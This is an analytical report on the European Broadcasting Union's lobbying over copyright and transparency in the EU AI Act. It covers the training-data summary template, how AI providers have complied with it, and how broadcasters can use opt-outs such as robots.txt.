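# The European Broadcasting Union's lobbying on copyright and transparency in the EU AI Act

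## What the EBU wanted from the AI Act, and who else was lobbying

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) is an alliance of public service broadcasters such as the BBC and France Télévisions. It is best known for the Eurovision Song Contest, but it also exchanges news and music among its members, negotiates sports rights for them and lobbies lawmakers on their behalf. It lobbied on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and which entered into force in 2024. The EBU wanted AI companies to disclose what they train their models on. It also wanted media organisations to have a workable way to refuse the use of their content for training, and rules on labelling synthetic content that would not burden broadcasters.

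### Owner of content, user of AI

The EBU has 115 member organisations in 57 countries and another 33 associates in Asia, Africa, Australasia and the Americas. Membership reaches well beyond the EU. Canada's public broadcaster, an associate since 1950, became a full member in June 2026, according to Advanced Television's *CBC/Radio-Canada becomes full Member of EBU* (2026). The EBU has its head office near Geneva and lobbies on EU law through an office in Brussels. According to its guide for members, the Brussels team works with the legal department, follows EU policy, develops common positions with the members and lobbies for them. The team has previously worked on net neutrality, radio spectrum, copyright and data protection.

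The EBU calls its members "both copyright holders and copyright users". By the EBU's figures, they invest €20 billion a year in original European content. They own their news bulletins and drama, but they also broadcast music, films and footage that belong to other people. AI developers collect what broadcasters publish, while broadcasters themselves use AI tools for translation, subtitles and archives. The EBU could therefore welcome heavy duties on AI developers and still resist duties that would fall on its members' newsrooms.

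The Act makes roughly the same distinction, between providers and deployers. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, a provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. A broadcaster is a deployer if it subtitles its programmes with a bought-in tool, and can be a provider too if it builds a tool and runs it under its own name. Most of the copyright argument concerned the providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. In 2023 the European Parliament called them "foundation models".

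### From proposal to law

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 6 December 2022. Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Timeline of Developments*. That vote opened the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, Council and Commission agree the final text of an EU law. They reached a political deal on 9 December 2023, according to Radel-Cormann's *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act* (2024).

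Formal approval took another half year. Parliament voted on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the text appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July (EUR-Lex, *Procedure 2021/0106/COD*). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (European Commission, *AI Act enters into force*, 2024), though its obligations apply in stages. According to the law firm VdA, a July 2026 regulation known as the AI Omnibus has since postponed several obligations and changed some provisions.

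The Commission wrote its proposal a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, and the Council settled its position within a week of the launch. Only Parliament had yet to settle its position when generative AI became a political issue, and it added a copyright disclosure duty to the text.

### How the EBU's priorities moved

The EBU's AI lobbying began with general requests. In its response to the Commission's White Paper on AI, the EBU (2020) asked for transparency, accountability and the prevention of bias in algorithms. A year later, in reply to a copyright survey and not in the debate on the Act, the EBU (2021) warned that training AI on protected material may infringe the right of reproduction. It asked the Commission to clarify the scope of the text and data mining exception, a rule in the 2019 EU Copyright Directive that lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis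 unless the rights holder has reserved that use. The EBU saw no need for new law on most of the survey's other questions, such as who owns what an AI system produces.

None of this appears in the objections to the AI Act that the EBU published on 9 September 2022. In the EBU's *AI Act* (2022) the trouble was the "high-risk" category, whose systems carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. The EBU feared that the category was broad enough to catch ordinary media tools, and it objected on two counts:

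- Systems that write complex text, or generate or alter images, audio and video, should not count as high-risk by default. At public broadcasters, the EBU argued, editors review the results and take responsibility for them.
- The draft treated all biometric identification and categorisation of people as high-risk. That could sweep in software that suggests tags for an archive, or that recognises a politician's face or voice in old footage.

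The second objection makes sense to anyone who has to search decades of recordings. Face recognition that names the minister in a 1987 interview uses the same kind of technique as face recognition that picks a suspect out of a crowd, so a category based on the technique covers both uses. The EBU also listed the recognition of monuments, a weaker example because it does not involve biometrics. It asked for flexible transparency rules for programmes with visual effects, an early form of its later position on labels. The statement does not mention copyright or training data.

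ChatGPT changed the agenda. In May 2023 the EBU called its members to a meeting, *AI & Copyright* (2023), to "trigger a first discussion" of public service media's position on training generative AI with their content. The invitation noted that the topic was gaining ground among EU policymakers because of the AI Act. On 15 June, the day after Parliament's vote, the EBU's *AI and Data Protection Meeting* (2023) opened with a Commission official's presentation on the future of the Act.

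By 2 October 2023, when the EBU published its priorities for the trilogue, generative AI and copyright came first. The EBU's *AI Act* (2023) notes that generative systems are built on content scraped from the whole web, quality journalism in particular, and that some also retrieve it live when answering. This leaves media organisations with a dilemma. If they allow the use, chatbots give better answers, and a chatbot that names and links its sources helps people find the broadcaster. But the same content also supports the AI companies' business, and if people turn to assistants first for information, the media lose both audience and revenue. The EBU called this a "huge risk of cannibalization". Several public and private media organisations had already blocked ChatGPT's crawler, the program that collects web pages for OpenAI.

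A public broadcaster has a remit to inform everyone, including people who ask a chatbot, so it has a reason to want its reporting in the answers even when nobody pays for it. A newspaper publisher faces the same choice but probably feels this reason less strongly. The broadcasters' remit may be why the EBU's October text doesn't call for a ban on training or for compulsory licences. The EBU asked to know what data AI companies used. It complained that OpenAI had stopped saying which datasets it used, so a broadcaster could no longer tell whether its content was among them. Disclosure helps a broadcaster whether or not it wants its content used, so the EBU welcomed Parliament's disclosure duty and offered to help make it practical.

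Two older concerns remained lower on the EBU's list. It supported telling users about certain AI systems, provided the rule was workable. It also still worried about archives, but for a new reason. Negotiators were discussing a wider ban on biometric identification, and the EBU feared the ban could cover automated tagging.

### The other lobbies of autumn 2023

Many of the other groups that wanted more transparency went further than the EBU. On 26 September, thirteen organisations of authors, performers and journalists called for informed consent and fair pay for the use of their work in training, in CIAM's *Joint Statement on AI and Draft AI Act* (2023). They argued that the existing opt-out could not work unless developers had to be open about their data. They also rejected broad exemptions from labelling for art and free expression, whereas the EBU wanted flexibility for such productions.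 The Society of Audiovisual Authors, which represents the collecting societies of screenwriters and directors, also opposed broad labelling exemptions in SAA's *EU legislators* (2023). It added that a summary of training data would not be enough, and that authors needed a full and current list of the works used.

Press publishers had organised earlier, in July, when they signed the letter in GESAC's *AI Act and use of copyright-protected content in AI systems* with book and music publishers and film producers. They wanted developers to keep detailed records from the start of development, wherever the training took place. If a developer failed to keep them, the law should presume that it had used the work in question. Akin Gump's *Writers Plead for Transparency Obligations on Generative AI* (2023) reports that in October writers' groups, book publishers and booksellers issued their own statement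 against training on pirated books.

The closest comparison with the EBU is VAUNET, the association of Germany's private broadcasters, which has about 160 members. Like the EBU, it represents companies that both own programmes and use AI. But VAUNET's *Position on the AI-Act-E and the ongoing trialogue* (16 October 2023) contains redrafted legal text. VAUNET wanted to replace Parliament's "summary" with full documentation and to oblige developers to negotiate in good faith over permission to use protected works. It also proposed that the law treat any use of a work published in the EU as taking place in the EU, so that developers could not avoid the rules by training elsewhere. The EBU's October priorities contain nothing equivalent to these proposals.

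Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the open licences of that name, and Communia, which campaigns for the public domain, wanted developers to be more transparent about all their training data. They argued in their *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023) that copyright should not be the only reason for openness. The two groups wanted to keep the text and data mining exceptions as they were, and they opposed an item-by-item list of works as impractical and unnecessary. They also wanted lighter duties for small and non-commercial developers.

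The technology industry wanted no new copyright duties. On 27 November, six trade associations argued in DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023) that existing EU law already covered AI training through the text and data mining exception and its opt-out. They said the copyright provisions had been added late, without an impact assessment, and did not belong in an Act about health, safety and fundamental rights.

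France, Germany and Italy posed a more serious threat to Parliament's disclosure duty, which was a rule for foundation models. On 18 November they circulated a paper opposing binding rules for such models, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported. They preferred a code of conduct, under which companies would publish technical information about their models and face sanctions only after repeated breaches. Five days later about fifteen creators' organisations demanded that the negotiators put transparency "back at the heart" of the Act, according to Mangin's *AI Act, fifteen creative industry organisations want stricter provisions on system transparency*. In their text, CIAM's *Europe's creative community urges*, they called themselves "deeply alarmed" at the prospect of light-touch self-regulation.

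### What the EBU signed

Rights holders often published joint statements, but the EBU does not appear in the lists of signatories. The table compares four joint texts on the AI Act from the negotiating period with two coalitions that the EBU did join.

| Date | Joint text | Signatories named | EBU among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July 2023 | Publishers, producers and authors' societies on the AI Act | 12 | No |
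| 26 September 2023 | Authors, performers and journalists on the AI Act | 13 | No |
| 8 November 2023 | Coalition on the European Media Freedom Act | 19 organisations | Yes |
| 1 February 2024 | "Over two hundred organisations" for approval of the AI Act | 106 | No, but the list is incomplete |
| 13 March 2024 | Creators and rights holders on Parliament's approval of the AI Act | 18 | No |
| June 2026 | Public and private broadcasters on the AI Act's labelling guidelines | EBU and private broadcasters' groups | Yes |

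The signatories of the 1 February 2024 statement urged the member states to approve the Act at a meeting the next day. The list in CEPIC's *EU AI ACT Statement* (2024) has 106 names, about half of what the coalition claimed. The European Alliance of News Agencies is not on it, although EANA (2024) announced that it had co-signed. The EBU's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it did not sign.

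The EBU's publications at the time, however, suggest that it lobbied separately from the coalition, though both welcomed more openness about training data. On 31 January, one day before the joint statement, the EBU (2024) published its own welcome for the Act, which quoted Wouter Gekiere, the head of its Brussels office, and did not mention a coalition. The EBU and the coalition also published separate texts on the day of Parliament's vote in March. In SAA's *EU AI ACT Joint statement from European creators and rightsholders* (2024), eighteen organisations asked for a formal role in drafting the template for the training-data summary. In the EBU's text (2024), Gekiere spoke first of disinformation and of the balance between AI providers and the businesses downstream of them.

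The EBU was willing to join coalitions. During the same trilogue season, it joined eighteen other organisations in defending the independence of public broadcasters (EBU, *Broad coalition calls for safeguards for independent public service media*, 2023). It also appears alongside VAUNET and other private broadcasters in the EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026). Its members' double position is the most likely reason it did not sign the 2023 demand for strict labels without exceptions. They broadcast fiction, use visual effects and license other people's work, so the EBU had little reason to support such a demand.

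### Why agreement with the law does not prove influence

The final Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The EBU had asked for disclosure, but the dates make it hard to credit the EBU with this rule. Parliament adopted its disclosure duty on 14 June 2023, so the EBU was endorsing an existing clause when it published its priorities on 2 October.

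The EBU may have lobbied privately before June, but it held what it called a first discussion of the subject only in May, and others had already been more vocal. More than forty associations and trade unions backed the Authors' Rights Initiative's *Authors and Performers Call for Safeguards Around Generative AI* (2023), a letter to the EU institutions dated 19 April. Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, a copyright blog post from before the vote, says Parliament was considering the duty in response to growing calls for transparency.

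The EBU could still have helped to save the duty in the autumn, when France, Germany and Italy attacked the rules for foundation models. But so could almost every other group on the rights holders' side, and Parliament was defending its own text. Some of these groups also had documented access to Parliament's negotiators. On 8 November speakers from the media group Schibsted, Sony Music and the Danish Rights Alliance, but not the EBU, argued for disclosure in the Parliament building. CEPIC's *Meeting with Key Negotiators and Experts of the European Parliament* (2023) lists Dragoş Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, among the confirmed attendees. The July coalition, VAUNET and the EBU also used the same phrase, calling Parliament's proposal "a step in the right direction".

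Evidence of influence would have to be more specific than this, such as a negotiator crediting the EBU, or the text moving towards something the EBU had already asked for and few others wanted. Disclosure is a poor test because so many groups wanted it. Flexible treatment of audiovisual productions is a better one, since the EBU had asked for it in September 2022 and the authors' groups were openly fighting it a year later. Even there, film producers or national governments may have pressed for the same change, and trilogue negotiators work in private.

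## Disclosure of training data

In October 2023, the EBU complained that broadcasters could not tell whether AI companies used their content, and offered to help make Parliament's disclosure clause "actionable". Based on this complaint, one test of the law that followed is whether a broadcaster can look up a model and learn if the developer trained it on the broadcaster's work.

### From protected works to all training content

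Article 28b(4)(c) of Parliament's 2023 text would have required providers of generative foundation models to document and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their use of copyright-protected training data. Article 53(1)(d) of the final Act requires providers of all general-purpose AI models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content, using a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models.

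Parliament's version and the negotiated text both require developers to publish a summary of their training data. Parliament never proposed the full list of works that some authors' groups wanted. The negotiators mainly widened the summary to cover all training content, including personal data, AI-generated text and works whose copyright has expired. This helps broadcasters because a developer cannot leave out a source by arguing that copyright does not protect it. Open-source developers must also publish a summary.

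The final text requires less detail. Recital 107, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and should take account of trade secrets. It gives the example of a developer listing its main datasets and describing its other sources in prose. Parliament's clause had no such limits and would have required developers to provide information about protected works specifically. Under the final text, a developer can describe a huge collection of web pages without saying how much of it is protected by copyright.

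The EBU's description of the duty to disclose training data changed between January and July 2024. In January it welcomed "transparency obligations on training data" as part of a first step towards a better balance between AI systems and content providers. In March it expected AI providers to "shed some light" on their data, and noted that some provisions still needed clarifying. By 12 July, when the Act appeared in the Official Journal, the EBU (2024) said that providers must "disclose the data used to train their models". The March wording was the most accurate. The July wording may just be shorthand in a press quote, but it overstates the duty, because the Act requires only a summary.

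All three statements also said that broadcasters would learn more about how AI systems use their content. Such use goes beyond training, but the summary does not have to cover articles that a chatbot fetches live to answer a question, unless the model is also trained on them.

### What the template requires

The Act left the level of detail to the AI Office. Its consultation in summer 2024 received more than 430 responses, and 111 stakeholders later commented on its plans. The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect. The table follows the fields in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

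| Field | What the provider must publish | What may stay undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Provider and model names, types of content, size within one of three bands, languages, latest collection date | Exact size and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | Names of large datasets, with links where available, and a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether the provider has commercial licences, and for what media (text, image, video, audio) | Licensors and terms |
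| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Names that are not public |
| Scraped websites | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour, collection period, kinds of site, and a list of the top domains | Other domains, individual pages and works |
| User data | Whether the provider trained on chats or on data from its other services, and which services | Amounts |
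| Synthetic data | Whether the provider trained on AI-generated data, and which models produced it | Amounts |
| Other sources | A description in prose | Amounts |
| Data processing | Measures to respect opt-outs and to remove illegal content | Details of internal practices |

The size bands are so wide that a developer who trained a model on two billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) ticks the same box as one who used nine trillion. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data for one medium, such as text or video.

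The most useful field for a broadcaster is the list of scraped domains. The provider lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took from each. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported that the scope of the rule caused confusion when the template came out. The 10% most naturally refers to the number of domains rather than to a share of the content.

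The list covers only what the provider scraped itself or had others scrape. Many providers also train on Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, which falls under public datasets. If a broadcaster's pages reached the provider through that archive, the summary need not include the broadcaster's domain.

The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they trained on content from a domain that is not on the list.

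### What a broadcaster could learn

If a large developer trained on content scraped from a million domains, it would have to list the 100,000 that supplied the most content. Both numbers are invented for this example.

A national broadcaster ranked 800th and a regional broadcaster ranked 60,000th would both be on the list. Each would learn that the developer trained on content from its site and that the site supplied more than most, but not how much the developer took, which pages it used, or whether the material was news text or video drama. A local radio station ranked 400,000th would not be on the list. From the summary alone, it could not tell whether its site was one of the 900,000 unlisted domains or whether the developer had never visited it.

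A small firm that crawled a million domains would list only 1,000 of them, because the limit of 1,000 names is lower than five per cent of the total, which is 50,000. The national broadcaster would still be on the list, but the regional one would drop off. The limit applies whenever a small firm crawls more than 20,000 domains.

Even the national broadcaster cannot fully determine from the disclosure whether a developer used its programmes, because many of them are on video platforms. A developer that took them from YouTube would list YouTube's domain, so the broadcaster could not tell whether its own channel was used.

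Broadcasters can also use the crawler names to search their server logs for visits, provided the crawlers identify themselves accurately. A visit does not prove that the developer trained on the pages, but it gives even a radio station a reason to ask the developer about them.

A large public broadcaster could therefore get the basic answer the EBU wanted, which was whether its content had been used for training, but small stations mostly could not. This was true at least for content on the broadcaster's own website and for developers that do their own scraping.

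### Objections and defences

Within a week, a coalition of forty rightsholder organisations, from record companies and film producers to journalists' unions, rejected the template in a joint statement of 30 July (Coalition of rightsholders, 2025). They also rejected the Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, the voluntary code for providers of general-purpose models. They said the template would not give "sufficient" transparency about most of the protected works in training data. They accused the Commission of largely ignoring their feedback, called the result "a betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives" and asked the Commission to start revising the package.

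The EBU did not sign, although the European news agencies' alliance and an anti-piracy group that represents broadcasters did. It had not joined earlier joint statements either, so its absence does not show that it was satisfied. The EBU's Intellectual Property Group met on 17 September. The group's page links to the template and the Code, but only members can open the presentations.

Commercial broadcasters have been more explicit. In its *AI Principles for Audiovisual Media Services* (2026), the Association of Commercial Television and Video on Demand Services in Europe calls the Act's transparency duty "an essential first step". It wants rights holders to see the web addresses of the training material, whether access was public or restricted, and which opt-out signals the developer recognised. It accepts that access to this information could be "tiered as appropriate", which would allow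 developers to show some details to rights holders without publishing them.

Some groups that wanted openness for reasons other than copyright were also disappointed. Open Future, a think tank that works on the digital commons, had proposed its own design for the summary. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future recognises in the template its own list of data sources and its demand that disclosure cover every stage of training. But it had asked for precise figures on the size and composition of datasets, and the AI Office chose approximate ranges instead.

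The European Commission defends the limits mainly by arguing that the Act requires a summary, so a list of individual works would go too far. It says licensed data needs little detail because the rights holders, as parties to the contracts, already know about them. The Commission also wanted to protect how developers select and combine their data, and to keep the work manageable for smaller firms. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the template as an "easy-to-use document" in IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* (2025).

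Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) calls training data one of the AI industry's most closely guarded secrets. According to the EBU, OpenAI cited competition and safety when it stopped naming its datasets.

*The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025), published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, sets out the economic argument. Developers would have to negotiate with millions of rights holders, and for many small sites, making a deal would cost more than the fee. A short list of domains lets developers leave those sites out. Bruegel also argues that fully applying copyright law would endanger Europe's access to the best models. It concedes that leaving out small publishers may bias training data against smaller languages and cultures.

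Bruegel's argument is about the cost of licensing, however, and the EBU's request would cost developers much less. To identify the top 10% of the domains it scraped, a developer has to rank them all, so it already has the complete list and could check whether any broadcaster's domain is on it. A yes or no answer would reveal almost nothing about how the developer filters or mixes its data, so trade secrets are a weak reason to refuse. Developers may well fear that their answers will be used in lawsuits, but under recital 107 the summary is supposed to help rights holders enforce their rights. Of the template's concessions, making these answers voluntary probably hurt broadcasters most.

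### What providers have published

Developers have had to publish summaries of the training data for new models since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by then, they have until 2 August 2027, and may leave gaps if they explain why the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve. The AI Office could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. During that first year, it planned not to penalise signatories of the Code that cooperated in good faith, according to Culture Action Europe's *Final AI Code of Practice Published*.

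Few developers were quick to publish summaries of their training data. In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released major models since August without a meaningful summary. OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their data. An exhaustive search described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) had found five summaries by 12 January 2026. In March, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that open-source developers were ahead of the large companies.

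Many more appeared around the start of enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin counted 39 in early August. By the beginning of December it had listed 80 and graded 64 of them for transparency and usefulness. The table gives a selection from the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*.

| Provider | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
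| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

The grades are one research group's judgement, on a scale it designed, and its factual findings matter more here. In August, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no provider had indicated which specific websites it crawled. That field, the only one that could have answered the EBU's question, was empty in every summary the lab had examined. Some companies, including Mistral, had also left out the names of their crawlers, so broadcasters could not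 search their logs for them.

Most providers said they used Common Crawl but did not say which version. Common Crawl is released in dated snapshots, and anyone can search a snapshot for a domain. If providers had given the date, a broadcaster could at least have checked whether its pages were in the snapshot the provider started from.

The researchers also found some of the wording vague. Microsoft, for instance, wrote that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content, which leaves unclear whether it did. Google covered a family of models in one document, although the models differed significantly.

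In *EU AI Act Training Transparency*, Maynard found that no official register of the summaries exists when compiling an independent dataset. Finding them took a lot of manual work. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. A broadcaster that wanted to check every major model would first have to search for each summary.

In December the AI Accountability Lab still listed 46 models that, by its preliminary analysis, needed a training data summary but had none. They included two video generators, OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1, whose training data is of interest to television companies.

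The better grades went mostly to smaller and more open developers. Their summaries show that developers can fill in the template well, though a company that trains on openly licensed data has less to hide and fewer rights holders to worry about. A large company that discloses nothing about its domains is harder to excuse, because the Commission had already considered trade secrets when it limited the list to the top 10%.

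Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that disclosure will not make AI companies accountable while the practices and reasoning behind their systems stay hidden. This criticism is fair if the aim is, for example, to judge bias, where it matters how a developer selected and filtered its data. The EBU's question was narrower, and a complete list of domains would largely answer it.

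### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models and order corrections. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

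Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies had received questions about copyright compliance. Virkkunen did not name them, but said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal requests about copyright. If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not responding.

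These first requests put pressure on companies that had published nothing or had not replied. Their effect on companies that published a summary without the domain list is less clear. The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, and a missing list is easy to spot. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers before the regulator, wrote on 2 December about requests for information, not fines. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool. A broadcaster can hope that the regulator will obtain a better summary, but the Commission's notice rules out checking whether a model trained on a particular work, such as a programme.

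The law therefore meets the EBU's demand for disclosure, but developers hardly meet it in practice. They have a binding duty, broader than the one the EBU endorsed in 2023, and most of the large ones now publish something. Yet a public broadcaster usually still can't tell from the major companies' summaries whether they trained on its content. Enforcing the existing 10% rule would solve much of the problem for large broadcasters. Small stations would still depend on developers' goodwill unless the Commission required developers to answer requests.

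## Opt-outs and the duty to respect copyright

A broadcaster that wants to keep its content out of future AI training depends on the opt-out in the 2019 Copyright Directive, which the AI Act obliges developers to respect. Even a complete summary of the training data would not let the broadcaster refuse the use of its content.

### How the opt-out works

The directive's rules on text and data mining apply in four steps:

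1. Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it. Developers copy works when they collect training data, so they need either the owner's permission or an exception in the law.
2. Article 4 provides the exception for text and data mining. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it to extract information such as patterns and trends, including for profit, without asking or paying.
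3. Under Article 4(3), the rights holder can expressly reserve this use "in an appropriate manner", such as a machine-readable signal for content online. This is the opt-out.
4. Once the rights holder has opted out, the exception no longer covers the work. A developer then needs permission, which the rights holder can refuse or sell.

A developer can therefore treat the lack of an opt-out as permission. Opting out also has no effect on universities and archives that mine works for scientific research, because Article 3 gives them a separate exception that rightsholders cannot opt out of.

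The usual opt-out signal is robots.txt, a text file listing the pages that a website's operator wants crawlers to leave alone. The file is only a request, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Gemeinsames robots.txt-Signal gegen KI-Training*, and a crawler that ignores it can still read the pages.

### The EBU's 2021 reply

The EBU raised doubts about this system well before ChatGPT was released. In its May 2021 reply to a survey for the Commission, it asked whether the exception allows AI training on any lawfully accessible data, whatever the purpose, and whether it covers training a system to produce creative content. These questions were reasonable because the term "text and data mining" suggests software that searches thousands of articles for a pattern, whereas a model that writes news reports or scripts can compete with the works it was trained on.

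The EBU wanted an opt-out that was "practical and widely accessible" for rights holders and users. It suggested combining machine-readable technology with licences or contracts, and asked the Commission to clarify which measures count as "appropriate". It also warned against limiting the opt-out to commercial uses, which would widen the exception because rights holders would be unable to refuse non-commercial mining.

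EBU members were united in opposing a central national or European register of opted-out works because it would be difficult to set up and costly to keep up to date. Broadcasters have particular reason to worry about this because they put out new material every hour, and a single programme may contain music, photographs and footage that belong to several other people.

In its reply, the EBU did not oppose AI training as such. It thought that letting authors block training through their moral rights, which protect an author's personal link to a work, would probably hold back innovation where the training leads to no creative output.

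In its October 2023 priorities, the EBU described media organisations blocking OpenAI's crawler but made no separate demand about opt-outs. The 2021 reply is therefore the best evidence of what it meant by a workable opt-out.

### The duty in the AI Act

Article 53(1)(c) of the Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs, including with state-of-the-art technology. Before the Act, if a developer ignored a broadcaster's opt-out, the broadcaster could only go to court. Now the AI Office can also examine the developer's policy and fine the developer for breaching this duty.

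Copyright is territorial, so a developer that trains a model in the United States can argue that European opt-outs have no force there. Under Recital 106, however, any provider placing a model on the EU market should comply with the duty, wherever the copying for training took place.

This is weaker than the rule on training abroad that VAUNET had proposed, because a recital helps courts interpret the Act but cannot create an obligation by itself. The Act also regulates the provider's policy, and does not make copying in California a copyright infringement in Europe.

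### What signatories of the Code promise

Providers can use the copyright chapter of the Code of Practice to show that they meet this duty, but signing it does not prove that they comply with copyright law itself. The table describes the chapter's five measures.

| Measure | What signatories promise | Where the promise stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Policy | To keep one up-to-date document on copyright compliance and assign staff to carry it out | The Code only encourages them to publish a summary |
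| 1.2 Lawful access | Not to circumvent paywalls or other effective technical barriers, and not to crawl sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent large-scale infringers | Pirate sites that no court or authority has identified |
| 1.3 Opt-outs | To follow robots.txt and other established machine-readable signals, and to publish information about their crawlers | Data that others collected independently |
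| 1.4 Infringing outputs | To take proportionate technical steps against output that unlawfully reproduces training content, and to prohibit infringing use in their terms | For open-source models, a warning in the documentation replaces the prohibition |
| 1.5 Complaints | To name a contact, accept electronic complaints and deal with them within a reasonable time | No fixed deadline |

Measure 1.3 matters most to broadcasters. A signal other than robots.txt counts if a standards body has adopted it, or if rights holders widely use it and the parties have generally agreed on it in talks at EU level. Such signals could include metadata in a video file, which would stay with a programme if it were moved to another site. But without a standard or an agreement, a broadcaster that embeds its own notice cannot rely on signatories to follow it.

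The measure applies only when a signatory runs a crawler or has one run on its behalf, so it excludes data that others collected. This exclusion also matters because many developers use Common Crawl. Copyright law still applies to ready-made datasets, but a broadcaster would have to rely on the law rather than on the signatory's commitment.

Signatories that also run search engines are encouraged, but not required, to make sure that opting out of training doesn't directly harm a site's place in search results. A public broadcaster needs people to find its news, so even a small risk of disappearing from search could deter it from opting out.

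The rightsholder coalition of July 2025 rejected both the Code and the template. The European Parliament's 2026 resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, is milder. Parliament welcomed the direction of the Code's copyright chapter but noted its shortcomings and the fact that some providers had not signed. It wanted signatories to publish their copyright policies and handle complaints within set time limits.

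### If a broadcaster blocks a crawler today

Suppose a national broadcaster edits its robots.txt file in December 2026 to block GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data. OpenAI promises in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* to keep respecting such controls, so GPTBot should stop collecting the broadcaster's pages. Other companies' crawlers will continue until the broadcaster blocks them too.

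Blocking OpenAI's crawler does not delete copies that OpenAI made earlier or remove anything from models already trained on them. Article 4 allows a developer to keep lawful copies for as long as it needs them for text and data mining, and does not specify whether a later opt-out ends that permission. A broadcaster that waited until 2026 to block the crawler may therefore have left years of its news archive in training sets.

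A broadcaster's robots.txt file does not cover copies of its work on other sites, because the file applies only to the website that publishes it. If the broadcaster puts its documentaries on YouTube, YouTube's file applies to crawlers there. If a newspaper republishes one of its reports under licence, the newspaper decides whether to block crawlers. The broadcaster can argue that its opt-out covers the work wherever it appears, but a crawler visiting the newspaper's site would not detect that opt-out.

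Broadcasters must decide separately whether to let AI assistants use their news in live answers. OpenAI uses a different crawler for ChatGPT's search, so a broadcaster that blocks only GPTBot leaves its news available for answers. It can block the search crawler too, but it then loses links and readers. Blocking also doesn't improve answers about the news. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that a joint study by the EBU and the BBC found significant problems in 45% of the AI assistant responses it tested. If reliable broadcasters withdraw, assistants may have to use worse sources.

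Websites should soon have to name fewer crawlers individually to opt out. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft announced that they would honour a single robots.txt entry against AI training. Kevin Kelley, an Anthropic employee, submitted the technical draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google in 2027, according to Cornelißen. OpenAI has promised to do so "in the coming months", and Anthropic has begun work without giving a date.

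A broadcaster could use the entry to refuse training on its drama while allowing it on selected news pages. But it has to add the entry itself. Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that no existing rule in a robots.txt file, even a general block on all crawlers, counts as a shared training preference.

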